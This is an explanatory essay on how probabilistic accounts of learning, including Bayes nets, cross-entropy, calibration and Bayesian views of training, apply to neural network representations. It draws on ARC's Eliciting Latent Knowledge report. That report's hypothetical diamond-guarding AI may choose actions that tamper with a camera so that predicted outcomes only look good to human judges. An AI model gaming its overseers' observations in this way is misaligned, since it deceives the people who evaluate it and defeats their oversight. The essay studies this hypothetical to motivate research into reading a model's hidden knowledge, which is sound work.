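# What probabilistic accounts of learning say about neural network representations

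## Learning as a joint distribution with hidden variables

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks recognise images, transcribe speech and, in large language models, produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Engineers can inspect every weight of a network and still be unable to tell what it has learned about the things its data describe.

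In one statistical description, learning from examples means estimating a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Making a prediction means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the others. Some variables, called hidden variables, influence the data without appearing in them, as an illness influences a list of symptoms. If this description holds for neural networks, the numbers computed inside a network as it processes an input should represent a distribution over the hidden variables, and researchers might be able to recover that distribution from them. This matters for AI safety, where researchers would like to find facts inside a network that its outputs leave out.

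### Labels, joint distributions and conditioning

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as the name of the animal in it. The network has to produce labels for unlabeled inputs. An input seldom determines its label completely, so the usual target is the conditional distribution p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input.

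The University of Toronto's *Generative Classifiers* (2017), a set of lecture slides, obtains this target from a joint distribution by a recipe that always works in principle. The learner first estimates p(x, y), the probability that a given input and a given label occur together. For the input at hand it then divides by the total probability of that input:

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x, y) over all labels y.

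Marginalising removes a variable by adding up the probabilities over all its values. Conditioning fixes some variables at their observed values and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

The same operation applies to variables that nobody labels. Roweis (2006), in *Latent Variable Models*, notes that a variable may be unobserved sometimes or always, and at training time or at test time. The name of the animal is unobserved only at test time. A latent variable, or hidden variable, is never observed, so the learner has to posit it. Lecture notes from Columbia University (2014) describe the standard procedure, which is to write down a joint distribution over the observed and hidden variables, compute the conditional distribution of the hidden variables given the observed ones, and use the result to form predictions.

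A learner does not have to model a joint distribution, though. The Toronto slides contrast generative models, which estimate p(x, y), with discriminative models, which fit p(y | x) directly and do not model how the inputs arise. Naive Bayes is generative and logistic regression is discriminative, yet the two can have the same formula for p(y | x) and the same parameters, differing only in the criterion used to choose those parameters. The last layer of a neural network classifier is itself a discriminative regression. The form of a classifier's output is therefore poor evidence that it has modelled anything except the label.

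### A diamond, a thief and a camera

Suppose a vault holds a diamond and a camera watches it. Each night, a thief steals the diamond with probability 0.1. In half of thefts, the thief also tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Nobody else tampers with it. The image therefore shows a diamond if the diamond is present or if a thief has tampered with the camera. Three yes-or-no variables describe the night: whether the diamond is present, whether the camera has been tampered with, and whether the image shows a diamond. Only three of their eight combinations can occur.

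| Diamond | Camera | Image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | intact | diamond | 0.90 |
| missing | altered | diamond | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| missing | intact | empty pedestal | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

This table is the joint distribution. Adding up the rows in which the image shows a diamond gives 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, the marginal probability of that image. Conditioning on the image means removing the last row and dividing the other two by 0.95. The probability that the diamond is present is then 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947, and the probability that it is gone and the image is false is 0.053.

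Bayes' rule packs the calculation into one line. It multiplies the prior, the probability before the evidence came in, by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divides by the overall probability of the evidence:

p(present | image) = p(image | present) × p(present) / p(image) = 1 × 0.9 / 0.95 = 0.947.

The result, the posterior, is only a little above the prior of 0.9 because a diamond on screen is weak evidence that the diamond is there. The image always appears if the diamond is there, but it also appears in half of all thefts, so seeing it only doubles the odds from 9:1 to 18:1. An empty pedestal on screen, by contrast, makes a theft certain, since only a theft can produce that image.

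If a guard opens the vault every morning and records whether the diamond is there, the diamond's presence is a label and the problem is ordinary supervised learning. If nobody opens the vault, its presence is a latent variable and the data consist only of images. A diamond appears in 95 percent of them, but different combinations of theft and tampering rates could produce that figure.

### Bayes nets

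A table can store the joint distribution of three variables, but it soon becomes too large as more are added. The Toronto slides mention images of handwritten digits with 16 by 16 pixels and 256 shades of grey. A full table for one such image would need 256^256 entries, a 617-digit number.

A Bayesian network, or Bayes net, is a more compact way to specify a joint distribution. In the definition that Stanford CS221's *Bayesian networks*, slides for an introductory course on artificial intelligence, give, it is a graph in which arrows run between variables without ever forming a loop. Each variable has a small table with its probabilities given the variables whose arrows point at it, and the joint distribution is the product of the small tables. For the vault the product is

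p(theft) × p(tampering | theft) × p(image | theft, tampering).

With three variables this saves almost nothing. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, thirty tables of at most eight rows each are enough to specify the probability of every combination. This requires assuming which variables are independent of which, and those assumptions may be wrong.

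Inference in a Bayes net can run against the arrows, from effects to causes, and it then links causes that were independent. In an example from Stanford CS221, either a burglary or an earthquake sets off a burglar alarm. The two events are independent, and each has a probability of, say, 0.05. Once the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises to about 0.51. Learning that there was an earthquake lowers it back to 0.05, because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm. This effect is called explaining away, and it is the reason for computing the hidden variables' joint distribution instead of a separate score for each. In the vault, likewise, proof of tampering would lower the probability that the diamond is present from 0.947 to zero.

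Answering arbitrary questions about arbitrary Bayes nets is computationally intractable (Stanford CS221), so any system that reasons this way about a complicated world has to approximate.

### Weights and activations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute a new list of numbers from the previous one. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and the pattern they form for a given input is the network's representation of that input. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

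The difference matters because a probabilistic account has two kinds of unknowns, which a network represents in different places. How often thieves come and how often they tamper are facts about all nights, and a network that has learned them must store them in its weights. Whether the diamond is there tonight is a fact about one night, so a belief about it can only form in the activations, after the network receives tonight's image. "What the network has learned" may refer to either the stored frequencies or the belief about tonight.

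### The predictor in ARC's report

The vault comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The system's core is a predictor, a network trained to output a distribution over something observable. Here the predictor takes video from the camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted outcome looks good to them. Some of those actions may look good only because they interfere with the camera.

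To reason about such a predictor, Christiano and colleagues have to specify how it works internally, so they use a test case in which it performs inference in a Bayes net. The net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions and the second part of the video, plus any number of others, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions to their observed values. It then computes the joint distribution of all the other nodes given these values, and outputs the distribution over the second part of the video. An appendix replaces the net with a more realistic design, a variational autoencoder, whose notation distinguishes weights from activations. The parameters, θ, are the same for every case and change only in training. For each case, the model produces two distributions over a vector z,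 which represents what is happening in that case. The first is based on the first part of the video and the actions, and the second also uses the second part of the video.

In the test case, if the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the joint distribution over the nodes. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the predictor contains this information even though the video conceals it, and the rest of their report builds on that conclusion. The remaining task is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. The conclusion is sound within the test case, but whether it holds for real networks depends on whether they predict the right video by modeling the tampering. Christiano and colleagues think a predictor could hardly foresee what the camera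 will show after tampering without representing the tampering. This is persuasive for elaborate plans unlike any in the training data, but for familiar plans, a learned association between certain actions and certain images could be enough to predict the video.

The report uses the Bayes net as a test case for training methods. It seeks a method that yields honest answers however the predictor works, so one possible predictor on which a method fails is enough to reject that method, even if nobody will ever build the predictor. The report does not claim that networks contain Bayes nets. It says that any model training produces will reason in a "messy and complicated way", with simple heuristics, different models for different situations, deduction, and algorithms nobody has thought of. It does consider it "pretty likely" that a realistic predictor would use something similar to Bayes-net inference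 among its other strategies, but offers no measurements to support this. A footnote adds that the arguments extend immediately to richer probabilistic models, and that the extension to non-Bayesian models is less obvious.

### Text as the output of a camera

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply the picture to language models. They treat any operation that maps the world to data as a camera. For a language model, this operation starts with events and people writing about them, continues through the internet, and ends with the scraping, filtering and tokenising of the training text. A good predictor of the final text needs some model of both the world and the collection process. They describe such a predictor as "a sort of Bayesian network" whose hidden states correspond to aspects of the world.

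A prompt then plays the same role as the image in the vault. The model infers which states of the world most probably led to the text, and from those states it predicts the text that comes next. The date of writing is also a hidden variable, because text, unlike camera frames, need not arrive in chronological order. The inference depends on the rest of the joint distribution. In one example, a model observes that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to return to his family, while one that had learned that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

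This inference is limited because a user can condition the model only on observations, not directly on facts. A prompt written as a newspaper article selects the worlds in which such a text gets into the data, and in some of those worlds the article is a forgery. Similarly, in the vault example, the vault still has a 0.053 probability of being empty when the diamond appears on screen. Adding the web address to the prompt helps, but the address is also an observation, and someone could have faked it.

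Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model would have to simulate more of the world than the author of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They also expect diminishing returns, so the model would represent the writer's immediate surroundings in detail and more distant things ever more coarsely. They base this on what good prediction requires rather than on examining a model's internals, and they list rival hypotheses about what a language model is, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent with its own aims.

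A reader of the forum version posted by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues objected that the framing seemed extremely strong. A co-author replied that they did not expect a model to implement "anything like a Bayes net or literal back inference" and called both conceptual handles. The account is therefore mainly about behaviour. A language model's outputs, even on unfamiliar prompts, should be roughly those that inference over hidden states would give, but how the network produces them remains open.

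### Five claims in one picture

The picture combines at least five largely independent claims, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

The weakest claim is that a network's outputs match a conditional distribution of the data. In the vault example, a program that prints 0.95 every night exactly matches the frequency of diamond images, even though it stores only that number and has no information about thieves.

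Another claim is that training acts like Bayesian updating from a prior over weights to a posterior. If a coin lands heads in three of four tosses, maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable, puts the chance of heads at 3/4. Bayesian updating from a uniform prior keeps a distribution over the coin's bias and predicts heads with probability 2/3. Knowing which of these methods a network's training resembles is not enough to determine what its activations contain. A programmer could even set a small network's weights by hand, without any training, so that it performed exact inference about the vault.

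Another claim is that activations carry a posterior over latent variables. A network can give correct outputs without one by storing a suitable answer for each kind of input. Conversely, the activations may hold an accurate posterior that the final layer distorts, making the output probabilities wrong.

Even where such a posterior exists, its variables need not be the ones people care about. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with one node for every position in space, recording what is there, so that "the diamond is in the vault" is a function of very many nodes. They also work through a version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead by fixed rules. Observers see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and the predictor conditions on these counts by discarding every history of the grid that conflicts with them. Its posterior is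 over individual cells, but the observers think in terms of objects. Christiano and colleagues admit they have no precise way to specify the functions that should translate between the two sets of variables, or even to say why such functions should exist.

The last claim is that a model's answers are coherent, meaning that a single joint distribution could have produced them all. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.95 to the camera showing a diamond, 0.9 to the diamond being in the vault, and 1 to the camera showing the diamond if it is there. The probability that the diamond is there, given that the camera shows one, must then be 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. If the model gives 0.8 instead, no joint distribution fits all four answers, though each may sound reasonable alone. Coherent answers can still be inaccurate, for example if the joint distribution behind them has the wrong rate of theft.

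## What the training loss rewards

The loss measures how badly a network's outputs fit the examples, and training lowers it. Networks that output probabilities usually train on cross-entropy. For each example, this loss is −log q(y | x), where q(y | x) is the probability the network assigned to the label that occurred. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

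### The minimum of cross-entropy

Suppose inputs and labels come from a fixed distribution p(x, y). For a single input x, the expected loss is the sum over labels of p(y | x) × −log q(y | x). Rewriting −log q as −log p + log(p/q) and averaging over inputs splits it into two parts:

expected cross-entropy = H(Y | X) + average over x of KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x)).

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average of −log p(y | x), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. No network can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over labels of p log(p/q), the extra expected loss from predicting q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, so the sum of p log(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is zero. Equality requires q = p. The expected loss is therefore minimized only when q is the true conditional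 distribution p(y | x).

If the true probability of a label is 0.7, a network that predicts 0.7 has an average loss of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611 nats, which is all entropy. A network that predicts 0.9 has an average loss of −0.7 log 0.9 − 0.3 log 0.1 = 0.765 nats, and the additional 0.154 is the divergence. Accuracy does not distinguish the two networks, because both predict the same label and are right 70 percent of the time.

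The derivation applies to the average loss over the whole distribution, but training uses a finite set of examples. If every training input is different, a network large enough to memorise them can give each recorded label a probability of 1 and bring the training loss to zero, even if the true probability of each label was 0.7.

In the 1980s, researchers usually trained neural networks to minimise the squared difference between output and target. Baum and Wilczek (1988), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed reading the outputs as probabilities and maximising the log-likelihood of the examples, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy. In their running example, medical diagnosis, the inputs are symptoms and each output is the probability of a disease. Expected squared error is also lowest at the true probability, so the two losses differ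 mainly in how training reaches it. Suppose the correct output is 1, and a network whose last step is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), outputs 0.01. The slope of the loss with respect to z is 0.99 in size under cross-entropy but only about 0.02 under squared error, so a network trained on squared error would hardly learn from this confident mistake. Baum and Wilczek pointed instead to outputs that are already nearly right, where the slope of the squared error is also small. Practitioners had been working around this by using targets such as 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0.

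### Discriminative and generative training

Discriminative training fits only p(y | x) in the factorization p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x). Murphy (2007) points out in *Overview of machine learning* that p(x) is then irrelevant unless parts of the input are missing.

*Neural Networks* (Jordan and Bishop, 1996) shows that when there are only two labels, a discriminative network needs to compute only one number, z, for each input. This number is the log of the likelihood ratio plus the log of the prior odds, and by Bayes' rule the probability of a label is the logistic function of z. For the diamond image in the vault, where the posterior odds were 18:1, z = log 18 = 2.89. The network need not represent how likely the image is with the diamond present (1) or missing (0.5), because any two likelihoods in the ratio 2:1 give the same z.

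Generative training charges for the input as well:

−log q(x, y) = −log q(y | x) − log q(x).

The added term can be far larger than the original one. A label with ten equally likely values carries at most log 10 = 2.3 nats, while a 16-by-16 image with 256 shades of grey can carry up to 1,420. Murphy credits Geoffrey Hinton with a similar observation, that a video stream constrains a model's parameters much more than its captions do. A generative model can also learn from unlabelled data and be used for tasks that a classifier cannot do. In Jordan and Bishop's example, a network is trained on normal mammograms, and a new image with a low p(x) is flagged as unusual and sent to a clinician. They add that a model of the inputs can fill in missing measurements.

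These benefits do not guarantee anything about the hidden variables, because the loss on x rewards a good fit to the images, however the model achieves it.

### Next-token prediction as a joint distribution

A language model learns from text without separate labels, but each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability combines these predictions into a joint distribution over whole strings:

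P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}).

Taking logarithms turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum, so the cross-entropy of a string is the sum of the losses on its tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that the KL divergence decomposes in the same way. Fitting the joint distribution of text is equivalent to fitting every next-token distribution, weighted by how often its context occurs. Training a model discriminatively to predict each next token therefore also trains it as a generative model of whole strings.

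The loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so a low loss guarantees little about the model's predictions in rare contexts and nothing about its predictions in contexts that never occur. Aboulalaâ also stresses that the objective contains no term for truth, so a high probability means that a passage is typical, whether or not it is correct.

The variables of this joint distribution are tokens. If a hidden variable z, such as the author's location, influences the text, the probability of a string is

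P(w) = sum over z of P(z) × P(w | z),

and each prediction is likewise a sum over z:

P(next token | context) = sum over z of P(z | context) × P(next token | z, context).

The right-hand side contains the posterior over z that, in the probabilistic account, the network represents. But cross-entropy depends only on the left-hand side, and different terms on the right can add up to the same total. In the vault example, suppose the theft rate doubles to 0.2 and the share of thefts with tampering rises to three quarters. Diamond images still appear 95 percent of the time, so cross-entropy on independent nightly images does not change. Tracking hidden variables is more useful for predicting long sequences, because information that does not affect the next token may affect a later one.

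### What a classifier can discard

A representation allows the minimum loss if it preserves p(y | x), so inputs with the same p(y | x) can share one pattern of activations without raising the loss. The coarsest adequate representation of an image is its list of label probabilities. A network that classifies pictures as cats or dogs can discard the animal's pose, the lighting and the room, unless they help predict the species.

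In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this merging, called neural collapse. They kept training image classifiers after the error on the training set had reached zero. In the layer just before the output, the activations for all training images of a class converged towards a single point, and the points for different classes ended up equally far apart. This fits the derivation, because if every image of a cat has the target "cat, probability 1", they all have the same conditional distribution and the loss does not reward separating them. But collapse can merge too much when labels are uncertain. If a blurred animal that people would call a cat 70 percent of the time is labeled simply "cat" in the training set, collapse moves it to the same point as the clearest cat.

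In practice, classifiers keep much information that their labels do not require. Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested this indirectly in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019). They took networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, froze the weights, and trained a simple classifier on the last hidden layer for other tasks. The activations supported finer distinctions than the original labels, such as between models of aircraft, which would have been impossible if the networks had mapped every airliner to the same point. In *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen used synthetic images in which they controlled whether a feature such as shape, texture or colour determined the label, and found that training only partially suppressed the irrelevant features.

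One reason is that cross-entropy has no term that penalises surplus information. A network with random weights already passes much of its input forward, and training has to remove only what interferes with predicting the labels. The network has to merge inputs when a layer has too few possible states to keep them distinct. Baum and Wilczek point out that if all information passes through a layer of l binary units, the network can produce at most 2^l different outputs (1,024 for ten units), however many weights it has.

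The training loss thus allows a classifier to either discard or keep a latent variable. If we can read a variable off a classifier's activations, we have evidence that the activations contain it, but not that predicting the label required it.

### Calibration as a test

At the minimum of cross-entropy, a network's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Events to which it gives a probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Even the program that always prints 0.95 is calibrated. Miscalibration is more informative than calibration, because it rules out a match with the true conditional distribution.

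A network can be calibrated even if training has not reached the minimum of the loss. If a network says 0.9 wherever the true frequency is 0.7, a rule that replaces 0.9 with 0.7 saves 0.154 nats per prediction on average, and training should already have found such a simple improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument for whole strings. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. If we multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale all probabilities to add up to one, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), where q(A) is the model's total probability for A and p(A) is the actual frequency of A. If this difference is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would reduce the loss.

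Early results on image classifiers went against the prediction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues, 2017) reported that modern classifiers were overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions could be well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed good calibration on such questions after pretraining, the stage of predicting text, and much worse calibration after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between classifiers and language models to training practice. Developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on unseen data starts to rise, whereas developers of language models watch that loss and stop when it does.

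Multiple-choice questions are convenient because one token contains the whole answer. Each answer to an open question can be phrased in many ways, and the loss does not directly score the combined probability of those phrasings. Nakkiran and colleagues handled this by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two datasets of mathematics questions and two of factual questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

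They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind, such as lowering every 70 percent confidence to 60 percent, would reduce its loss. To make such an adjustment while producing text token by token, a model must estimate how likely it is to end up with each answer, even before the first token. They conjecture that a model trained on cross-entropy will be calibrated when this estimate is easy to learn. The conjecture assumes that the model will have learned the estimate if it is easy to learn. Partial theorems and the experiments support this assumption.

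Nearly all base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with less than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Calibration failed on the mathematics questions when models wrote out their reasoning first, since a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models were then underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share was well below 100 percent. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on modules for five base models to predict each model's distribution of answers directly from the question. The better a module predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model tended to be.

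This is evidence about a model's internals as well as its outputs, because a module can learn the distribution easily only if the base network already computes something close to it. But the evidence is about which answer the model will give, and we can learn little from it about which hidden facts the model inferred on the way.

Calibration can even require a model to make false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no learnable pattern. It shows that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts has a lower bound roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues extend this result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.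 A calibrated model that lacks a date spreads its probability over many dates, and sampling picks one of them. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids these errors but fits the text badly. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a calibrated model to make such errors on facts that appear repeatedly, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic.

### Calibration after post-training

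After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Part of this post-training often replaces cross-entropy with a reward, which changes the optimal output probabilities. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. A model that chooses A with probability q is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4q, so it is right 58 percent of the time if it matches the true probability (q = 0.7) and 70 percent of the time if it always chooses A. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability of choosing A towards 1, even if its information about the question has not changed.

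Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of Mistral-7B, and their results are consistent with this. A version fine-tuned only on example responses, still with cross-entropy, remained better calibrated than one that also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Kalai and colleagues add that most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90 percent.

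Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of post-training on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with and without chat formatting. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They computed it both from the probabilities of the four answer letters and from the percentages the models gave when prompted about each option in turn. The results below are averaged over the six models.

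| Version of the model | Error, answer probabilities | Error, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.062 | 0.393 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 0.193 | 0.548 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 0.220 | 0.608 |

Instruction tuning tripled the error in the answer probabilities while raising accuracy by 3.7 points, and the chat format made the error slightly worse. The right-hand column is high even for base models. Cross-entropy scores the probabilities a model gives to tokens. It treats a percentage written in the text as more tokens and does not reward it for matching those probabilities. The stated percentage also depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer as the model's own instead of the user's, stated percentages rose by 18 points on average.

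For many commercial models, stated confidence is the only kind that outsiders can measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers the models could not have known. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where zero is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25 percent. A poor Brier score doesn't by itself show poor calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent scores 0.21. A separate comparison of confidence with accuracy tests calibration more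 clearly, and it showed Opus 4.6 to be underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not an inevitable result of post-training.

Newer models also vary in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents answering questions, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 percent for almost every answer. On those answers, its average confidence was about 98 percent and its accuracy about 82 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

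The largest gap between stated probability and success rate comes from a task with no answer key. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They then removed problems that were already solved or badly posed. For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7 percent, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3 percent. Choosing problems by stated probability does not explain the gap, since a calibrated forecaster would still settle about 60 percent of the problems it rated at 60 percent. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or higher but only 5 of the other 70, so the stated probabilities did contain some information about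 difficulty. The result covers one model and one field, and several problems had related solutions.

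## Training as Bayesian updating over weights

Cross-entropy determines the best output probabilities, but many weight settings usually fit the same training set about equally well. In the Bayesian account of training, the weights are unknown, with a prior distribution before training and a posterior distribution given the training set.

This posterior over weights differs from the posterior over a latent variable given one input. Suppose a learner considers only the two earlier hypotheses about the vault, with theft rates of 10 and 20 percent. Both predict a diamond image on 95 percent of nights, so if the learner starts out thinking them equally probable, they stay equally probable however many images it sees. This even split is the posterior over weights. Whether the diamond is really there tonight is a latent variable. If tonight's image shows a diamond, the posterior probability that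 it is there is 0.947 under the lower theft rate and 0.842 under the higher one. A learner that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty averages these and gets 0.895.

### One set of weights or an average

Let w stand for all the weights of a network and D for a training set of n examples. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D),

where p(D | w) is the product of the probabilities that a network with weights w assigns to the recorded labels. To predict the label of a new input x, a Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

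p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over the posterior distribution of its weights. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for millions of weights, so researchers draw a limited number of weight settings from an approximate posterior and average the network's outputs.

Ordinary training is related to this posterior. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

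−log p(w | D) = sum over examples of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log p(w) + constant.

The negative log-likelihood of n training examples is n times the average cross-entropy. If the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², then −log p(w) equals ‖w‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Dividing the negative log posterior by n therefore gives, up to a constant, the usual training loss plus ‖w‖²/(2σ²n). The second term is the weight decay penalty that engineers add to keep weights small. With σ² = 1 and 50,000 examples, its coefficient is 0.00001. The coefficient shrinks as the dataset grows because a prior should have less influence when there is more data.

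Training with weight decay therefore searches for the weights with the highest posterior density, and it returns that one setting rather than averaging predictions over the posterior. In the earlier coin example, the single setting predicted 3/4 and the average predicted 2/3. The difference can be much larger for a network. Several weight settings may fit the training set equally well but disagree about a new input, in which case the average prediction is uncertain, while any one setting may give a confident prediction.

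### The prior over functions

A prior that looks neutral over weights may strongly favour some functions over others. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x. If each weight is drawn independently from −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, five of the nine combinations give the function that is always zero, two give x and two give −x. The zero function therefore has a prior probability of 5/9, even though every pair of weights is equally likely.

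In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues define the prior probability of a function as the chance that a randomly initialised network computes it. Conditioning on the training set then means discarding every random network that gets a training label wrong. The remaining functions keep their relative probabilities, so the prior alone determines which of them have the highest posterior probability. Earlier work, some of it by the same researchers, had found that random networks are strongly biased towards simple functions.

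Paul Christiano, a co-author of the ARC report, argued in 2020 that the prior implicit in ordinary training is strange. It depends on how engineers optimise the network, and may favour the weights with the smallest norm, those that training finds most easily, or those most robust to switching off random units. None of these preferences resembles what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. Christiano thought this mattered little when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, because the data then correct the prior. When the inputs differ, for example when a model trained on past forecasts must answer questions about the coming years, the prior largely determines the answer.

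His proposal was to learn the prior from people. A text Z would state background assumptions and models of the world. People would judge how plausible Z is, and a network f would learn to imitate the forecasts people make when they take Z as given. Training would then look for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + sum over examples of log f(y | x, Z).

This has the same form as the weight-decay objective, with a readable text, Z, in place of the weights. The difficulty is that, to compete with an ordinary network, Z would have to hold about as much information as the network's weights. Christiano later conceded that Z might have to look a lot like the weights.

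### Gradient descent and posterior sampling

Networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, takes a short step downhill and repeats. The random choice of batches makes the steps noisy. Langevin sampling, a method for drawing weights from a posterior, also combines downhill steps with noise:

w ← w − h ∇U(w) + √(2hT) ξ, where U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w).

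Here h is a small step size, ξ is fresh Gaussian noise and T is the temperature. After many small steps, the weights have a probability density proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), which is the posterior when T = 1. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the rule becomes plain gradient descent.

The resemblance led to the idea that SGD is an approximate sampler. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow the Langevin equation if its noise were equally strong in all directions and the same at every weight setting. With a constant step size, SGD moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to choose the settings so that the bouncing approximates a posterior. Ordinary training does not meet these conditions, because batch noise is stronger in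 some directions than in others and engineers usually reduce the step size until the weights settle. A tutorial, *MCMC* (2025), distinguishes the two methods by their aims, since SGD is used to find a single point and Langevin sampling to draw from a distribution.

SGD could still find each function about as often as posterior sampling would, even if its path through weight space is different. Mingard and colleagues tested this on small problems. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and squared error. They trained it from a million random initialisations, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded the labels it gave to 100 test images. They counted each list of 100 labels as one function, so there were about 10³⁰ possible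 functions. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates the posterior of a very wide network.

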